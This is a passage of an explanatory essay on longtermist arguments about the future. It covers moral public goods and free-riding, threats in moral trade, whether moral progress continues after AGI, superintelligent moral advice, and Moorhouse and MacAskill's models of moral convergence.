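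Threats could do more damage than any of this. Someone could win concessions by threatening to bring about what another person considers terrible. Suppose people devote 1% of all resources to carrying out such threats and the rest to the best possible uses. If bads and goods count equally, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count a hundred times as much, it scores 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent destructive threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent such threats.

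### Paying for what everyone values a little

Unlimited selfish wants are thus a problem for both the argument from wealth and ordinary moral trade. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, Forethought, 2026) describes a kind of trade that works much better when people have such wants. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. The name comes from Christiano, and the idea goes back at least to the economist Milton Friedman, who suggested in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did.

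Imagine 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good, whoever spends it, as much as one cent spent on themselves. Someone who gives a dollar alone gets only one cent's worth of value from it, so nobody gives. If they all agree to give a dollar, $1,000 goes to the good, which is worth $10 to each person, so everyone gains without becoming less selfish. But a person who free-rides, breaking the agreement while the other 999 keep it, gets $9.99 worth of the good and keeps the dollar, for a total of $10.99.

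The gain grows with the number of people who take part. In the paper's main example, a million people each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a good they all share. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a thousand times as much value. By contrast, two people with rival linear goals who trade can at most double what each gets, even if they find a use of resources that is nearly perfect for both.

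Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also compare three ways of controlling $100 trillion in a world of 10 billion people. If x is what a person spends on basic goods, y what they spend on copies of themselves, and g the total that everyone spends on the shared good, their satisfaction is:

satisfaction = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
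|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on copies is always worth 0.025 to the person who spends it, and a dollar that one person alone gives to the shared good is worth five billion times less. When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person. Giving is then worth more than buying copies, so each person keeps only $100 for basic goods and gives the rest. With fewer than five billion people, buying copies would be worth more even if everyone acted together, and the shared good would get nothing.

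This gives the objector an answer to the problem of unlimited selfish wants, since people who strongly prefer copies of themselves could still fund the shared good. But they would do so because of their agreement, not their wealth. The group of 1,000 would gain from its agreement even if each member had only a few dollars. Such an agreement needs enough people with power and a way to make sure that everyone pays. Abundance doesn't automatically provide either, so the claim that wealth leads to generosity now depends on institutions.

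### Who makes everyone pay?

A voluntary contract may not solve this problem. Suppose the 1,000 people may each promise a dollar, to be paid only if at least 900 of them sign. If exactly 900 sign, each signatory gets $9 worth of the good for $1. Anyone who doesn't sign gets the same $9 worth for nothing, so people sign only if they think their signature might decide the outcome. In the Forethought model, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

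Larger groups can do better or much worse. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1% of their own spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value the good at 0.001%, the contract succeeds 0.001% of the time, even though each signatory would get $900 worth of benefit for a dollar. Requiring everybody to sign removes the temptation to free-ride, but a single refusal then voids the contract.

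Better technology may not solve this. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that people able to alter their own minds could stop caring about the good before anyone proposes a contract. The organisers would then leave these people out, and others would pay for what they used to want. If everyone did this, there would be no contract. The organisers could commit in advance to include anyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might alter themselves first. Social pressure works mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour taxes, with power spread widely and voters choosing which shared goods to fund. However, taxation forces some people to pay for things they don't value and can neglect what minorities care about.

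A more speculative proposal would work without a government. In "evidential cooperation in large worlds", a person treats their choice as evidence about what similar reasoners choose elsewhere in a vast universe, beyond any possible contact. Giving a dollar to something they all value is evidence that many of them give too, and keeping it is evidence that they keep theirs, so free-riding makes no sense. Even a dictator could have reason to give. The proposal depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the choices of these distant strangers match. The three authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

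### Other kinds of wants

The case for spreading power widely also depends on what people's wants are like. In this section's first example, one person with $10 billion gave away 99.9%. If 1,000 people with the same preferences own $10 million each, they have only reached the point where giving would begin, so none of them gives anything to the shared good. If they can act together, the others match each dollar a person gives, for a total of $1,000, so they keep only $10,000 each and again give away 99.9%. Dividing wealth among people who can't cooperate can therefore reduce giving. Forethought finds the same pattern for several other kinds of diminishing wants, and in some cases a dictator gives even more than a coordinated public.

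Some people may instead give a fixed share of their money to good causes, whatever the price. This fits much of today's behaviour, since people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give much more of their income. Neither greater wealth nor better coordination increases the share such people give. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor still think linear wants may come to matter most. People with linear wants would be more willing to trade a safe holding near Earth for a larger, riskier one far away, so they might end up owning most of the universe.

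Cooperation also makes the choice of shared goal more important. A note to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical nationalist who values a dollar spent on their nation at 0.01 of a dollar spent on themselves, and a dollar spent on a good shared by all humanity at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each give a dollar to their nation, the nationalist values the total as much as $10 million spent on themselves. If all 10 billion people each give a dollar to the shared good, that figure is only $1 million, so the nationalist chooses the nation. Other groups might fund cruel punishments for wrongdoers, or leave vast regions of space empty as nature reserves. If all of humanity did agree on a shared good, they might choose societies of happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could get far more joy from the same resources.

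## Will moral progress continue after AGI?

Even a society that pays generously for its shared goals needs good goals, and the objector expects moral progress to supply them. Some historical evidence supports this expectation. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and now nearly every country that holds elections does. *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (Friedman 2007) cites counts of 40 politically free countries out of 158 in 1975, and 90 out of 193 in 2007.

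The causes of these changes matter because, if they keep operating after AGI, they might lead to widespread, accurate and motivating moral agreement, which Forethought calls WAM-convergence. Most people with power would then find the right moral view and act on it.

### How prosperity changes values

In *Changing Mass Priorities*, the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel (2010) trace much of the change to economic development. They used almost 400 surveys, many from the World Values Survey, to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put order and economic security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and political participation. Industrialisation moves a society towards secular-rational values, and the later shift to knowledge work moves it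 towards self-expression values. People who grow up taking survival for granted can prioritise other goals, and workers whose jobs require judgement get used to thinking for themselves.

In the surveys of 2005–2007, every high-income country ranked high on both scales, and every low-income and lower-middle-income country ranked low. Differences between generations also fit this account. Inglehart found that among people aged 65 or older in six West European societies, those who put economic and physical security first outnumbered those who put autonomy and self-expression first by 12 to 1. Younger generations valued autonomy more. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity as in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression".

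These are correlations, and Inglehart and Welzel say that testing all the causal links conclusively would take several books. Rich countries have also moved in the same direction more than they have converged, largely keeping their places relative to one another. A country's score in one wave of surveys predicts its score in the next almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 on the two scales. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which they hadn't vetted. It found a growing gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world over 40 years, on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

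Friedman thinks rising living standards matter more than high ones. People compare their living standards with their own past and with other people's, and doing well on one partly makes up for doing badly on the other. When most people are getting ahead, they worry less about staying ahead of their neighbours, so they can be more tolerant and generous. In the United States, anti-immigrant violence broke out in the 1850s and largely disappeared during the boom after the Civil War, but hostility returned in the long agricultural depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress passed discriminatory immigration laws after the downturns that followed the First World War, and reformed them in 1965, in the middle of a long expansion. Friedman acknowledges large exceptions, above all the 1930s, when the Depression strengthened American democracy. But he argues in *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005) that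 even a rich society can retreat into intolerance once enough people lose the sense that they are getting ahead.

In *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell draw on evolution to argue that people develop a morality that excludes outsiders if they detect signs, while growing up, that outsiders are a threat. Water fleas similarly grow armour where they detect predators. In safer conditions, people can extend their moral concern much further. *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by the same philosophers, therefore calls inclusive morality a "luxury good" and warns that it can erode if harsh conditions return or if enough people come to believe that they have.

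AGI could strengthen some of these mechanisms and stop others. Lasting security should favour tolerance, on Inglehart and Welzel's account and on Buchanan and Powell's, provided that everyone shares in it and nobody gains by making outsiders look dangerous. But if machines did all the work, jobs would no longer teach people to think for themselves. Friedman's mechanism would stop when incomes stopped rising, however high they were. Self-expression values are largely the values of common-sense utopia. Spreading them would help people build a free and tolerant society, but it wouldn't settle what to do with distant galaxies or whether it is wrong to own a contented digital servant.

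### Progress by whose standard?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the record of moral progress is good evidence for WAM-convergence, partly because we judge the past by values that the past produced. Whatever direction history had taken, people would probably see it as progress toward their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of glints on the water pointing straight at them.

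The change may also have had little to do with moral insight. Liberal values might have spread because of who happened to industrialise first and who won the Second World War and the Cold War, or because liberal societies do better economically. Trade and the fear of war also encourage conformity. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

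Inglehart and Welzel's data count somewhat against the view that moral progress was purely a historical accident, because prosperity goes with similar changes in societies with very different religions and histories. But the better prosperity explains the trend, the less reason there is to expect the trend to continue after AGI. Inglehart and Welzel point out that a government that represses educated workers harms its own economy, but repression would no longer do this harm if machines did all the work.

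An objector can reply that some changes of mind are better than drift. If a new moral view rests on arguments that would have persuaded people who held the old one, we have a reason to favour it beyond the fact that we hold it now. Some defenders of slavery, for example, relied on false factual claims about the people they enslaved. This is a good reply for particular reforms, but it requires looking at how each one happened. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reaches a similar conclusion about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. It argues that a general trend towards agreement can't by itself support realism, since people may come to agree for non-rational reasons.

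### What has got worse

There has also been moral regress. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill add examples that a total utilitarian might accept, such as mass incarceration and excessive caution about nuclear power and new medicines. The American fertility rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it had never done so, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably enjoying life in a rich democracy.

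They concede that all these cases are disputable, even for a utilitarian. They also think that people tend to overlook regress, because calling a change regress often means defending a view that is now taboo. Factory farming is the most troubling example for the objector because wealth helped to cause it. Richer people bought more meat, and industry found cheaper ways to produce it. Abundance might eventually end the practice by making good substitutes even cheaper, but that would remove the temptation without changing anyone's morals. The same people could then mistreat other kinds of beings that were useful to them.

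### Victims who cannot protest

Even if past moral progress was real, the process that mainly drove it may not solve the problems that remain. Women, workers and racial minorities won rights largely by organising, striking and arguing for themselves. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Neither can people who will exist only if someone creates them. Digital minds might be able to protest, but their makers could design them never to complain.

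Moral progress doesn't always depend on victims who can speak for themselves, because outsiders have won reforms too. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. Most Britons who petitioned against the slave trade had no personal experience of slavery, though formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano campaigned alongside them, and revolts in the Caribbean added to the pressure. Britain later pushed many other countries into abolition.

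But the animal laws have achieved much less than abolition did. They restrict particular methods, and factory farming grew to its present size despite them. Their supporters could also point to visible suffering, such as the distress of a beaten horse. A digital mind that enjoyed its servitude would show no distress, even if the servitude were wrong. Deciding how many people there should be is harder still, because a person who never exists can't suffer or arouse sympathy. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that the old mechanism may not deliver all the progress that remains, and the limited success of the animal laws supports that claim.

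Oscar Delaney suggested a more hopeful mechanism in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a summary of the companion essay. He wrote that most people do only what polite society requires, but a few actively seek the good and gradually influence the rest over generations. Wealth might help by giving people more time to think about ethics and by sparing children the worst abuse. Moorhouse replied that thinking about ethics would still have to compete with other leisure, as it does among the very rich, and that the most persuasive moral views might not be the right ones. Delaney thought people would still tend somewhat towards the truth unless it was less persuasive than error, and that a simple, popular view might come close to a complicated truth. If the right view is fussy, however, coming close could still mean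 losing most of the value.

### Advice from superintelligence

Perhaps moral progress has been slow because ethics is too hard for human brains. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. With superintelligent AI, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. AI could also settle factual disputes that look like moral ones. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

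Advice works only if people want it and act on it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is mistaken. Forethought also imagines someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight. Few people would change their plans. Explaining the arguments might not help either, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, points out that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. He works for Forethought, and puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten, partly because people might defer to superintelligent advice.

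AI advisers might also be worse at ethics than at other subjects. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued that AI training needs either large amounts of data or quick, easy feedback, and philosophy provides neither. AI could then become better at making bad arguments sound convincing than at finding good ones. Another participant replied that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs only thought while scientists have to wait for experiments. This participant added that AI systems had so far been fairly good at philosophy. Moorhouse agreed that moral reasoning is hard to train, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning is.

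Even people who all sought good advice and followed it might end up far apart. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk. If each person's view moves randomly and independently from a shared starting point, then after time t:

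expected distance from the start = k√t

expected distance between two people = √2 × k√t

Here k is a constant that depends on the size of the steps. A hundred times as much reflection leaves people ten times as far apart. But the model leaves out any pull towards a common answer, which the objector believes exists. If good arguments moved every view part of the way towards the same point at each step, the distance between people would eventually level off, and a strong enough pull would keep it small.

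Moral progress might also stop too early. People could settle space or make permanent decisions before they had finished reflecting, or adopt a false but catchy idea that discouraged further thought.

### Moral truth and motivation

Whether a common pull exists depends partly on whether there are moral facts to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that WAM-convergence is unlikely either way. If moral realism is true, different people may well arrive at the same beliefs. But the truth could be far from what people now want, and most might find it weird or even alien. On "externalist" views, someone can believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, so people might learn the truth and ignore it. On "internalist" views, moral beliefs motivate people, which gives them a reason to avoid learning inconvenient truths. For example, someone who doesn't want to give money away may prefer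 not to hear the case for charity.

If realism is false, morality needn't be alien, because it depends on what people care about. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People's preferences differ, so the future can't match everyone's preferences. On a subtler version, one outcome is better if you would prefer it after ideal reflection. But people would have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how to resolve contradictions among them, and no choice would be objectively correct.

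They would also have to agree on many details. Two people who both become classical utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. Others would have to settle what makes a life go well, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and exactly how the value of each good diminishes. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). On a fussy view, one disagreement may be enough to lose most of the value.

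The argument about realism seems weaker. The claim that the truth would be alien is a guess, and Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that reflection might make people want to promote the good if a strong form of realism is true. The argument about antirealism relies on there being many independent choices and nothing to draw people towards the same answers.

### Convergence without moral facts

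Moral views might converge even if there are no objective moral facts. People seem able to improve their moral views by reflection, in ways their former selves would accept, and they often trust the judgement of someone who has thought longer about a question. Evolution and the demands of social life might also lead many kinds of reflective beings to similar conclusions. For example, a society that wanted only paperclips and another that wanted only staples would both have reason to forbid theft.

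That example also shows the limits of the argument, because the two societies would still fill the universe with different things. People today likewise agree about health and wealth partly because these serve almost any goal, and that agreement may fade once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. Some of the apparent agreement among thoughtful people may also come from conformity.

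People might come to share a goal if everyone valued the mental states that are most attractive to the minds that have them. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people already value some experiences, such as intense exercise and sad films, that are unpleasant in other contexts. Some of their readers expected that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's goals closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever, since reflection could change both people beyond recognition.

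Many people expect humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less likely than it seems. Shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to the same narrow target, so if people do converge, the cause is probably something that would affect other minds too, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences. They therefore think that broad convergence and almost no convergence are both more likely than convergence among humans alone.

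### Which worlds matter most

Carl Shulman's August 2025 comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* implies that broad convergence could deserve most of our attention even if it is unlikely. If value is the product of many factors, a tenfold improvement might only raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible, whereas preventing a disruption in a world that reliably gets things right could save all of the best possible value.

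MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. If every factor is 0.5 and there are 100 of them, perfecting ten multiplies the value about a thousandfold but leaves it below 10⁻²⁷. With five such factors, perfecting one raises the value from about 0.03 to 0.06. MacAskill thought the best opportunities might lie in worlds with a few factors, especially if society has already got all but one right, or if an intervention can improve them all together.

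He agreed with Shulman about worlds where people converge on the right view, but not about worlds that score highly only because morality is easygoing. He pointed to a similar argument in Forethought's companion essay, which considers someone with a billionth of the world's power. If nobody converges, the future might have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. Increasing their power a hundredfold would raise this to about a millionth. If people do converge broadly, with Survival at 0.8 and Flourishing at 0.1, raising Survival by 0.00001 would also add a millionth (0.00001 × 0.1). Moorhouse and MacAskill think a lifetime of work could achieve more than that, so they think it is better to act as if convergence is possible than to seek power.

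Shulman's argument is about which outcomes most of the expected value comes from, but the objector also needs convergence to be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a convergent world worth 0.9 and a 90% chance of a world worth 10⁻⁹. Almost all the expected value comes from the convergent world, but the total is only 0.09.

MacAskill's estimates have risen to about that level. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the arguments in "Convergence and Compromise", then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. In their summary of that essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside the risk of futures with enormous suffering and attribute much of this optimism to the chance that some people will find the right view and trade with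 everyone else.
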